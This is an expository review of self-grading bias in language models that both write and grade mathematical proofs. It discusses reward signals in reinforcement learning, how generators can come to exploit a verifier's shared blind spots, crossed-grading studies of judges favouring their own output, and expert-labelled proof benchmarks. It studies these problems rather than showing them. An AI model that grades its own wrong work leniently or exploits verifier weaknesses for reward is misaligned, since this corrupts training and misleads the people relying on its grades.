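# Self-grading bias when one language model both writes and judges proofs

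## What it means for one model to write and grade a proof

Self-grading bias is the tendency of a language model to grade its own work more generously than the work deserves. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. Developers often use one model to judge another's output because its verdicts are quick and cheap. Some now train models to write proofs in the mixture of words and formulas that mathematicians ordinarily use, with a model's grades as the training signal. Sometimes one model ends up doing both jobs, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Its grading mistakes then affect how the next version writes proofs.

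The generator is the model, or the role of a model, that writes the proof. The verifier is the model or role that reads and grades it. A language model that grades text of any kind is usually called a judge, so a verifier is one kind of judge.

### Why a proof needs a reader

A computer can grade a problem with a numerical answer by comparing a model's answer with the known one. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give two reasons why this method does not work for proofs, with a competition problem for each. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad fixes positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n exceed d. The problem already states the conclusion, so there is no answer to compare. Problem 2 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad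 does have an answer, since it asks for all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n. Only a = b = 1 works, but a model can guess that from a few small cases without proving that no other pair works.

Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception, since a program can check each step. But most mathematicians do not write in such languages, and Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation into them as brittle.

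Someone has to read a proof to grade it, and reading it well takes time. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that one mistake or omission in a long competition proof can invalidate what comes after it. The grader has to find where the argument fails and decide how much of the proof fails as a result. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain that they built an automatic grader because expert grading takes time and money, but they call human experts the gold standard for this work. Researchers who test a verifier accordingly treat a qualified human's verdict, called the expert label, as the truth.

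### How a grade becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, some procedure gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) to make high-reward attempts more likely. For proofs in ordinary language, the verifier assigns the reward.

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop in detail for a small model. For each problem, the generator writes 16 separate proofs, and the verifier grades each one from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares the 16 grades and shifts the model's weights towards the proofs that scored above the group's average and away from those below it. A batch of 64 problems produces 1,024 proofs. An expert spending 15 minutes on each proof would need 256 hours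 to grade one batch, and a training run uses many batches.

A verifier makes a false accept when it passes a wrong proof and a false reject when it fails a right one. Suppose that a pass earns reward 1 and a fail earns 0, and that 2 of 16 proofs are right. If the verifier passes both of them and 4 of the 14 wrong ones, the average reward is 6/16, or 0.375. All six passed proofs are 0.625 above the average, so the four wrong ones get the same credit as the two right ones. On a harder problem, all 16 proofs may be wrong. If the verifier then passes one, training makes only that proof more likely. False rejects steer the generator away from right proofs.

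Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show formally that training with any kind of automatic check can reward accepted errors as much as right responses. Let r be the probability that the generator produces a right response, and h the probability that it produces a wrong response that the verifier passes. If the verifier passes every right response, training maximises r + h, so a generator with r = 0.5 and h = 0.1 gets the same reward as one with r = 0.1 and h = 0.5. They also prove that one cannot tell right responses from accepted errors using the training log without some further source of truth about correctness.

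The false-accept rate is the share of wrong proofs that the verifier passes. It is easy to confuse with the share of passed proofs that are wrong, which can be much higher. If a verifier with a false-accept rate of 30% grades 100 proofs of hard problems, 10 of them right, and passes every right proof, it also passes 27 wrong ones, so 73% of the proofs it passes are wrong. A false-accept rate that seems acceptable on easy problems can therefore mean that most of the training examples from hard problems are wrong.

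### How closely the two roles can be joined

One model can write and grade a proof in several arrangements, which differ in how much the verifier shares with the generator. They share the most when one prompt asks for both a proof and an assessment of it, so the model grades the proof in the same response, directly after the reasoning that led to it. The steps are slightly more separate when the model writes the proof and a later message in the same conversation asks for a grade. The conversation still shows that the proof is the model's own. This condition is called self-attribution, and a statement in the prompt such as "you wrote this" can also create it.

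Developers can also open a fresh conversation and give the same weights only the problem and the finished proof. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) calls this context independence and reserves model independence for review by a different model. A fresh conversation removes the earlier reasoning and any label showing who wrote the proof, but the model still has the same gaps in its mathematics and the same habits of phrasing.

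The generator and verifier are less alike when they are two checkpoints of one training run, meaning copies of the weights saved at different moments. This can happen unintentionally, because reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights at every step. If the verifier starts as an exact copy of the generator and stays frozen, then some thousands of steps later it is only an earlier checkpoint.

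Two models of one family, such as a large and a small one from the same developer's line, have different weights but usually learned from much the same text by much the same methods. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) distinguish self-verification, verification within a family and verification across families. They count a base model (a network before the later training that makes it follow instructions) as belonging to a different family from its finished version, so a "cross-family" pair can consist of two networks that share most of their training history.

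QED-Nano fits none of these arrangements, because its generator descends from Alibaba's Qwen3 and its verifier is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But as Song notes, models from different developers may still have similar training data or make related errors.

### Leniency, self-preference and shared blind spots

At least three faults could lead a model to accept its own wrong proof, and people tend to call all of them "bias."

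Leniency is a verifier's tendency to pass wrong proofs regardless of who wrote them, including its own. Self-preference is the extra credit a judge gives its own output beyond what the output's quality and the judge's general leniency explain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines it as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior output than a similarly inferior one from another model. A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the generator makes and the verifier regularly misses.

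We cannot distinguish these using only a verifier's score on its own proofs. Doing so requires at least a crossed design, in which each of two models grades the wrong proofs written by both models. The figures below are invented, and each cell gives a false-accept rate.

| | Wrong proofs by A | Wrong proofs by B | Average for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Verifier B | 30% | 30% | 30% |

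Both verifiers pass 30% of wrong proofs on average, so they are equally lenient. The two cells in which a model grades its own proofs average 35%, and the two in which it grades the other model's proofs average 25%. This 10-point difference is the own-error effect, the extra chance that a verifier passes a wrong answer when it wrote that answer itself. Any general difficulty in catching A's wrong proofs cannot explain the difference, because those proofs count once in each average (40% when A grades them and 30% when the other model does) and so raise both equally. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect similarly for questions about medical images, adjusting for both lenient verifiers and generators whose errors are hard for any verifier to catch.

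If the table had shown 50% and 50% for verifier A and 10% and 10% for verifier B, the own-error effect would be zero, but verifier A would still be a very poor source of rewards.

An own-error effect shows that authorship and acceptance are correlated, but not why. Two different mechanisms can produce this table. The first is ordinary favouritism, in which verifier A normally passes 20% of wrong proofs but passes 40% when it detects signs of its own style.

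The other involves no favouritism. Suppose model A treats as true the false statement that a function differentiable on a closed interval must have a bounded derivative there. (The function x² sin(1/x²), with the value 0 at 0, is a counterexample on the interval from 0 to 1.) Half of A's wrong proofs rest on this claim, and a quarter of B's do. Verifier A passes 80% of the proofs that use the claim and catches every other error, so it passes 40% of A's wrong proofs and 20% of B's. If verifier B misses 30% of errors of every kind, the whole table follows. Verifier A cannot tell who wrote a proof and would pass a student's proof with the same false step just as readily. A's wrong proofs pass more often only because they contain that step more often.

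The same applies to misreadings of the problem. If the critic misreads the problem as the author did, it can check every line fairly and still pass a proof of the wrong theorem. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system for open mathematical problems, lists as a limitation that the critic shares the author's reading of the problem statement, so the system is unlikely to catch a misinterpretation.

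The two mechanisms call for different tests and remedies. Hiding the author, or rewriting the proof in another style, should reduce favouritism but leave the false belief about derivatives unchanged. An effect caused only by blind spots should disappear when wrong proofs are compared within each kind of error, because there verifier A treats all authors alike.

### Why shared blind spots matter most for training

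Some of the three faults do more harm than others once a verifier's grade becomes a reward. If a verifier is equally lenient towards every kind of error and passes 30% of wrong proofs, a wrong proof gets an average reward of 0.3 and a correct one gets 1. The signal is weaker than it should be, but it still favors correct proofs.

Self-preference partly cancels out. The same generator writes every proof in the training loop, so a uniform bonus for the verifier's own work would raise all 16 grades equally, and GRPO uses only the differences between them. In practice the bonus could not be quite uniform, because it would not raise the grade of a correct proof that would pass anyway. The remaining bias acts like extra leniency towards incorrect proofs.

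A shared blind spot can make the reward signal favour wrong proofs. Verifier A from the second mechanism passes 80% of proofs that use the false claim about derivatives and catches all other errors. Suppose that on a hard problem, when the generator avoids the false claim, it finds a correct proof one time in ten and otherwise makes errors that verifier A catches. Attempts that avoid the false claim then earn an average reward of 0.1, while proofs that use it earn 0.8 and are probably easier to write. Training therefore favours the false claim. As proofs that use it replace other wrong proofs, the false-accept rate on the generator's work rises from 40% towards 80%, although the verifier has not changed.

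Verifiers are seldom equally lenient toward all errors, and any verifier has weaknesses that training could exploit, whether or not the generator shares them. But reinforcement learning can only reward what the generator actually writes. If the generator makes some error once in ten thousand proofs, the error will seldom appear among 16 attempts, and the verifier's weakness for it may do no harm for a long time. An error behind half of the generator's wrong proofs appears in almost every batch from the first step. When one model does both jobs, the verifier is weakest on the errors the generator makes most often.

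*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a loop that retrains a model on the answers its verifier rejects. The verifier accepts errors in its blind spots, so they never enter the training pool, and the model gets no direct signal that they are errors.

The usual tests of a verifier also miss blind spots of this sort. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a theoretical paper on repeated checking, argues that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still pass many of the errors its own generator tends to make. A false-accept rate measured on planted errors or other models' proofs may therefore be much lower than the rate that applies in training, and Han concludes that the verifier has to be tested on its generator's own errors.

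## Crossed grading experiments on general text: do judges favour their own output?

Researchers have mostly studied self-grading on ordinary text, such as product descriptions, news summaries, chat replies and medical advice. Such texts are rarely just right or wrong, so each study needs a proxy for the score a text deserves. The studies disagree about whether judges favour their own output, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of proxy.

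### Early findings: recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied three models that judged summaries of news articles. Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) summarises the result as a link between self-preference and self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own text from another's. Judges may favour their own summaries because they recognise them, but the link does not prove this, since some third factor could raise both.

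Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered an explanation of self-preference that doesn't require a judge to recognise its own text. It uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a given model and is low when the model would have given each next word a high probability. According to Żatuchin's summary, judges in that study gave higher scores to low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so self-preference would be one case of a preference for familiar text.

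If familiarity causes the effect, a human who writes in the model's usual style should get the same extra credit as the model. If recognition causes it, that human should get the extra credit only when the judge mistakes the text for its own.

### A strong model may be right to prefer itself

Both accounts assume that judges have an undeserved preference for their own answers, but counting how often a judge picks its own answer cannot establish that. For example, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line, answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled.

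How often a judge ranks its own answer above the others mostly reflects how good its answers are, so it is a poor measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the eight judges together also put Opus's answer first in 69.3% of all rankings. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing answers. Its answers were the weakest of the eight on average, and it still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

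### Separating writer, judge and ownership

The crossed design described earlier, extended from two models to several, can take the quality of the answers out of the comparison. Żatuchin describes each cell of the resulting table as a sum:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the share of trials in which judge j picks the text of writer i, and μ is a constant. The writer effect aᵢ measures how much the judges overall favour writer i's text, and the judge effect bⱼ measures how readily judge j picks model-written text in general. The bracket equals 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ, the own-model term, is the extra share a judge gives its own text. The last term, eᵢⱼ, is noise.

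In a complete table, the best-fitting γ is the average of the diagonal cells, where each model judges itself, minus the average of all the other cells. This calculation gave 10 points in the invented two-model table earlier. The own-error effect is γ measured only on wrong answers.

Żatuchin uses a permutation test to check whether γ could be due to chance. If ownership makes no difference, it should not matter which model's name is on which judge's column. The test keeps the numbers fixed, reassigns the judges' names in every possible order, and recomputes γ each time. The p-value is the share of these orders that give a γ at least as large as the observed one. Five models allow 120 orders, so p cannot fall below 1/120, or 0.008. Four models allow 24 orders and a minimum of 0.042, and three models allow 6 orders and a minimum of 0.17. A crossed experiment with fewer than four models therefore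 cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test, however many texts it uses.

Żatuchin applied the test to data from Laurito and colleagues' *AI–AI Bias* (2025). In that experiment GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote texts about 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. The same five models then chose between a model's text and a human's text about the same item, with each pair presented in both orders. The re-analysis covers 21,828 valid choices.

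| Texts | Share picked when judge and writer are the same model | Share picked otherwise | Own-model term | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The 95% interval for the pooled term runs from −0.008 to 0.046. In Żatuchin's simulations, the design detected a true effect of 0.034 in 80% of repetitions and one of 0.05 in 97%. The data therefore make a self-preference of ten points very unlikely for these models, but provide little evidence for or against one of two or three points. All five models share a far larger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones. They chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

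A more conventional analysis of the same data, which treats each choice as an independent observation, makes the pooled own-model effect look highly significant (3.9 standard errors from zero). But the cells of the table vary about four times more than random sampling of the choices would predict, so thousands of choices by five judges carry much less information than the same number of independent choices would. Żatuchin calculates that adding judges helps more than adding texts. Eight models with 200 trials per cell would have about the same power to detect a five-point effect as five models with 3,000.

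Judges also add noise when they choose a text by its place in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B did this on 72% of the items with its own product descriptions, which lowered the share it gave itself from 83% to 63%. Where the data allow a check, judges chose by position about as often on their own text as on other text (42% and 41%), so the habit probably does not hide a large self-preference effect.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. Whether models share the same taste matters to that business, but the calculations use public data.

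Żatuchin found one other published table of this shape, in Tan and colleagues' *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), with a very different result. Four models each received a question with two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. The own-model term for relying on the model-written passage was +0.148, with the smallest p-value that four models allow. Żatuchin attributes this to the fact that a model's own passage restates what the model already believes, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text that agrees with it. The product descriptions had no such link, because the human and the model both described an item from the same facts.

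### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to remove the advantage of strong writers is to let judges choose only between answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, a public test set. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25, one step on the scale. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 deliberately similar answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs.

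Each judge then saw its own answer beside an equal one, in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted a preference only if the judge picked its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, how often the same judge picks a designated answer both times when two other models wrote the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three had a self-preference close to zero.

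Seven of the 20 judges failed a basic competence test, which required picking the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured their own output by more than 0.08, four disfavoured it by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

Yang and colleagues present the subtraction as a way to remove general preferences for length or style, but it seems to remove them only partly. The designated answer in a baseline pair can come from any of the other models, so a preference for long answers helps some designated answers, hurts others and roughly averages out. But if the judge's own answers are long, the same preference consistently raises its self-picks. A judge can therefore get a positive score just because it writes in a style that it favours in anyone's text. The writer effect in the crossed formula would absorb this advantage where the other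 judges share the preference.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the source of the definition of self-preference used above, makes a similar comparison using cases where the judge's own answer is worse than the rival answer, so any vote for itself is undeserved. Earlier studies measured self-preference by the share of such votes. But a judge that answered a question badly may also be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, and a judge that guesses will vote for itself half the time.

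The correction repeats each comparison with the same rival answer, but replaces the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two votes counts as self-preference. In re-runs of four earlier experiments, with 37,448 queries in total and some tasks with checkable answers, the correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and 51% of the original findings stayed statistically significant.

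The correction also changes which models look most biased. On AlpacaEval, the figures for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of different sizes are as follows.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over votes for another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.2 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
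| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest models were close to guessing, and the old measure counts guessing as strong self-preference. The 32-billion-parameter model rarely voted for a worse answer, but it did so about twice as often when the answer was its own (22.3% against 10.4%). If this pattern holds for other model families, better judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favour their own answers.

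The result that most weakens the early literature comes from the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries about half the time, but they voted for other models' inferior summaries more often. The excess was negative in all four tests, between −17.8 and −22.8 points. Each test has only 59 to 173 cases, and GPT-5.2 decided which summary was inferior, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Still, the tests do not support the idea that these models favoured their own summaries.

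### Scoring criteria and ranking answers

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) study a format close to the marking schemes that proof graders often use. A judge reads one text and decides whether it meets each criterion. For open-ended text they used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 human-written criteria. Twelve models served as both writers and judges. The study treated the majority vote of five large judges from different model families as the correct answer.

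Each judge's ratio is the rate at which it wrongly passes criteria on its own texts divided by the rate on texts from unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of the criteria its own texts failed and 5.4% of those the other models' texts failed, a ratio of 1.54. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 17.0% and 24.1%, a ratio of 0.71. Of the twelve judges, six had ratios clearly above 1, four clearly below 1, and two indistinguishable from 1.

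On HealthBench's 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave its own output about 4 points more than its general leniency would explain, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own almost 11 more. Pombal and colleagues print the full table of judges and writers, which lets us apply the own-model formula. The twelve cells where a model grades its own output average about 1.5 points higher than the other 132, and nearly all of that difference comes from Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5. A pooled regression in the same study finds no average own-output effect, because judges that favour themselves and judges that do the reverse cancel out.

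These ratios depend on the comparison used. The majority vote includes a model from every judge's family, which makes the judge's own errors look more normal. When Pombal and colleagues left the judge's family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and that of GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, rose from 1.00 to 1.26. When they compared each judge's own text only with text from writers of similar quality, the ratio for Qwen3 235B fell from 1.12 to 0.95, so it no longer appeared to favour itself, while the ratio for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so it now did.

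The medical study by Ansari and colleagues found a much more uniform effect. Their main measure is the average rank an answer received from the seven other judges minus the rank its own model gave it. Averaged over all eight models, this is the own-model term of the crossed formula, in places instead of shares. Judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight favoured themselves, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An answer that moves up one place beats one more of its seven rivals, so 1.22 places is about 17 percentage points of head-to-head comparisons. Żatuchin's pooled estimate, for choices between model text and human text, was 1.9 points.

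The effect also appeared when the prompt listed no criteria, averaging +1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. In 200 simulated consultations between a model and a patient, the effect was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

The same judges also scored every answer from 0 to 5, and these scores appear to conflict with the ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Three other models showed a score difference close to zero or slightly negative. Most of this conflict probably arises because strict judges give everyone low scores, themselves included, and comparing one judge with the others does not correct for that. Strictness cancels out in the average over all eight judges, which is +0.17 points in favour of a judge's own answer.

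That is a small bonus on a five-point scale, but it is consistent with a shift of more than one place. The five models in the middle of the table had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, so a little extra credit is enough to move an answer past several others.

Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so "favouring itself" here means disagreeing with seven other models. GPT-5.6 Sol would get the same score if it were simply a better judge of clinical answers than the others and its own answers had strengths they missed.

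*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collects human judgements on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators chose the better answer, or declared a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models then judged the same pairs. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related writer (the same model or another in its family), the judge favoured the related answers, mostly on naturalness and overall quality. The finding cannot separate self-preference from a preference for models in the same family, but it shows that such a bias can persist when human judgements are the standard.

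### Testing recognition and familiarity

Pombal and colleagues test the two explanations from 2024 on HealthBench, along with answer length. They group texts by each property and recompute the ratio of wrong passes on the judge's own text to wrong passes on other text.

The ratio rises with length, from 0.96 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 1.10 for the longest. Length clearly influences judges in general. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places in rank.

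If familiarity explained the whole effect, the ratio should be 1 among texts of similar perplexity. In the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.03, measurably above 1. This is only a partial test, because a judge's own answers seldom have high perplexity for that judge, so the other three quarters contain too few of them to be informative.

To test recognition, they asked each of nine open-weight judges (models whose weights anyone can download) whether it had written each text. The ratio was 1.01 when a judge identified its own text and 0.78 when it did not. Judges therefore gave more credit to the texts they recognised, as Panickssery and colleagues found, but recognised texts got almost no excess credit, and unrecognised ones got less credit than other models' texts. The question may also not measure recognition, because a judge might be more likely to claim a text that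 it rates highly for other reasons. Żatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

The evidence that style contributes to self-preference is somewhat better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote both answers in a pair into one style, and self-preference fell by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin's review. In the medical study, judges favoured their own answers even with the names hidden, so they must have been responding to something in the text itself, whether wording, layout, length or choice of points.

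Models in the same family often share such features. In some of the studies Żatuchin reviews, judges never scored their own output but still rated models of the same family 3 to 12 points higher than expected. Ansari and colleagues find a family preference of 1.27 places, close to the 1.22 for a model's own answers. But each family in their study has only two models, and the family figure includes the model itself, so they cannot separate the two effects.

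### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the reference standard, which a study uses to decide how much credit a text deserves. The table lists the standard used in each of the main studies and one way it could make a judge appear to favour its own output when it doesn't.

| Study | Reference standard | Judge's task | What else could give a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
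| Żatuchin | The other judges' choices | Pick a model's text or a human's | The writer's text matches beliefs that only this judge holds |
| Yang and colleagues | Scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pick one of two equal answers | The judge favours a style in anyone's text and also writes in it |
| *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* | Another model's inferior answer | Pick the inferior answer or a better one | The other model's answer is worse than the judge's own |
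| Pombal and colleagues | Majority vote of five judges | Pass or fail each criterion | A strong writer's failures are harder to spot |
| Ansari and colleagues | The other judges' ranks | Rank eight answers | The judge is right and the others are wrong |

The standard used to measure self-preference can change the result, even for one model on one kind of text. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B slightly disfavoured its own answers to AlpacaEval requests (−0.060), though the model narrowly failed their competence test. On the same test set, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports that the model voted for its own inferior answers 6.8 points more often than for other models' inferior answers.

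Measured self-preference also depends on the judge's task. Ranking turns small advantages into large shifts in rank, and a choice between two texts forces a decision even when the judge has almost no reason to prefer either. Yang and colleagues had four judges that strongly favoured themselves pick a winner separately on each of five qualities, then took the majority, which reduced measured self-preference by 31.5% on average. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help.

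The studies also test different models, which differ in how much they favour their own output. Some tendencies recur across studies. Google's Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters favour their own output both in equal-quality pairs and on HealthBench, while Meta's Llama models tend to disfavour theirs in both (Llama 3.3 70B in the pairs, the two Llama 4 models on HealthBench). Anthropic's models are less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative self-preference score of all 20 judges in the equal-quality pairs, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked its own medical answers 0.65 places higher than the other judges did.

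Żatuchin's near-zero result and the medical study show the largest contrast, and they differ in several of these ways at once. Żatuchin tested models from 2024 or earlier that chose between a machine's text and a person's, while the medical study tested models from 2026 that ranked eight machine-written answers. Self-preference may be stronger in newer models, or it may appear mainly when a judge sees its own text beside other models' text. Running the 2026 models on the older task would help to distinguish these explanations, but nobody seems to have done so.

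### Why results on taste do not carry over to proofs

A judge that ranks its own open-ended answer higher than other judges do has not necessarily made an error, because there may be no fact about which answer is better. A proof either establishes its claim or does not, so accepting a wrong proof is an error even if every other judge accepts it too. If five verifiers all pass the same wrong proof, the writer effect in a crossed table includes their shared mistake and the own-model term is zero, even though the reward is wrong.

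Results on matters of taste could overstate self-grading bias for proofs. Much of the measured self-preference seems to depend on style and on qualities such as naturalness, and a verifier that checks each step of an argument may rely little on either. The medical study also found its large effect in a ranking format, whereas the verifier in the usual training loop grades each proof separately. The closest match among these experiments is the criterion-by-criterion grading on HealthBench, where some judges favoured their own output and others disfavoured it.

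These experiments could also understate the bias in proof grading. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out cases in which the judge's own answer is worse, and those are the cases in which a verifier produces false accepts. Product descriptions do not test the effect of beliefs shared by writer and judge, since the writer works from the facts it receives. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, where the text restated what the model already believed, the own-model term was almost eight times Żatuchin's pooled figure for product, paper and film texts. A model's proof is closer to those restated beliefs than to a product description, because its steps depend on what the model takes to be true.

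## Grading studies where the truth is known: proofs with expert labels, and checkable answers

Expert labels on proofs let researchers check a judge's preference for its own work without relying on other judges' opinions. Three research teams have had people with advanced mathematical training grade model-written proofs and then asked models to grade the same proofs. Others have used questions whose answers can be checked by a program or against a reference answer. Verifiers passed many wrong proofs in these studies, but the results seem to conflict on whether models grade their own wrong work more leniently.

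### How often verifiers pass wrong proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collects 272 proof problems in ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory, at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote proofs for them: OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

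Seven models then graded the same proofs. Each received the proof and a marking scheme and had to return only a number. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, whose grades agreed most closely with the experts', passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. This share is the false-accept rate, which Gonzalez and colleagues call the leniency rate.

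They also ran all seven judges with a stricter marking scheme that penalises theorems from beyond the course.

| Judge | Wrong proofs passed | Right proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

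The experts graded under the ordinary scheme, so some of the failures in the last column may be cases where a judge correctly applied a stricter rule. The stricter wording lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's false-accept rate by less than four points and Llama's by less than three.

A judge's overall pass rate is a poor measure of these errors. With the ordinary scheme, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge's rate, but it passed 39.6% of the wrong proofs and failed 12.3% of the right ones. Those mistakes make up 12.8% and 8.3% of all proofs, so they mostly cancel in the total.

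Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Annotators marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. They found at least one wrong step in 158 of the 200 solutions.

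A verifier in this study also marks every step, and a solution passes only if all its steps do. Under this rule, GPT-5 passed 10 of the 158 wrong solutions (6%), Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 15 (9%) and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 65 (41%). The first two rates are far below those in the table above, probably in part because one flagged step fails the whole solution, even if the verifier flagged the wrong step. GPT-5 also failed 6 of the 42 right solutions, and Gemini failed 8.

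The third set of expert labels covers newer models. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and tested eleven models as verifiers. GPT-5.5 passed about 26% of the wrong proofs at its two highest reasoning settings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 51% and Claude Opus 4.8 62%. But GPT-5.5 also failed 21% of the right proofs at its highest setting, compared with 4% for Opus.

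Kong and colleagues also checked the reasons verifiers gave, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a meta-verifier to compare each verifier's explanation with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of all the wrong proofs for reasons that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on a faulty or incomplete account of what was wrong.

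Kong and colleagues' selection of proofs may hide some blind spots. They had one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B from Shanghai AI Laboratory, grade each candidate proof several times, and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. They dropped problems whose proofs it consistently passed, assuming those problems were easy. But Intern may reliably accept a wrong argument on some of them, and those are the most important cases for studying shared blind spots.

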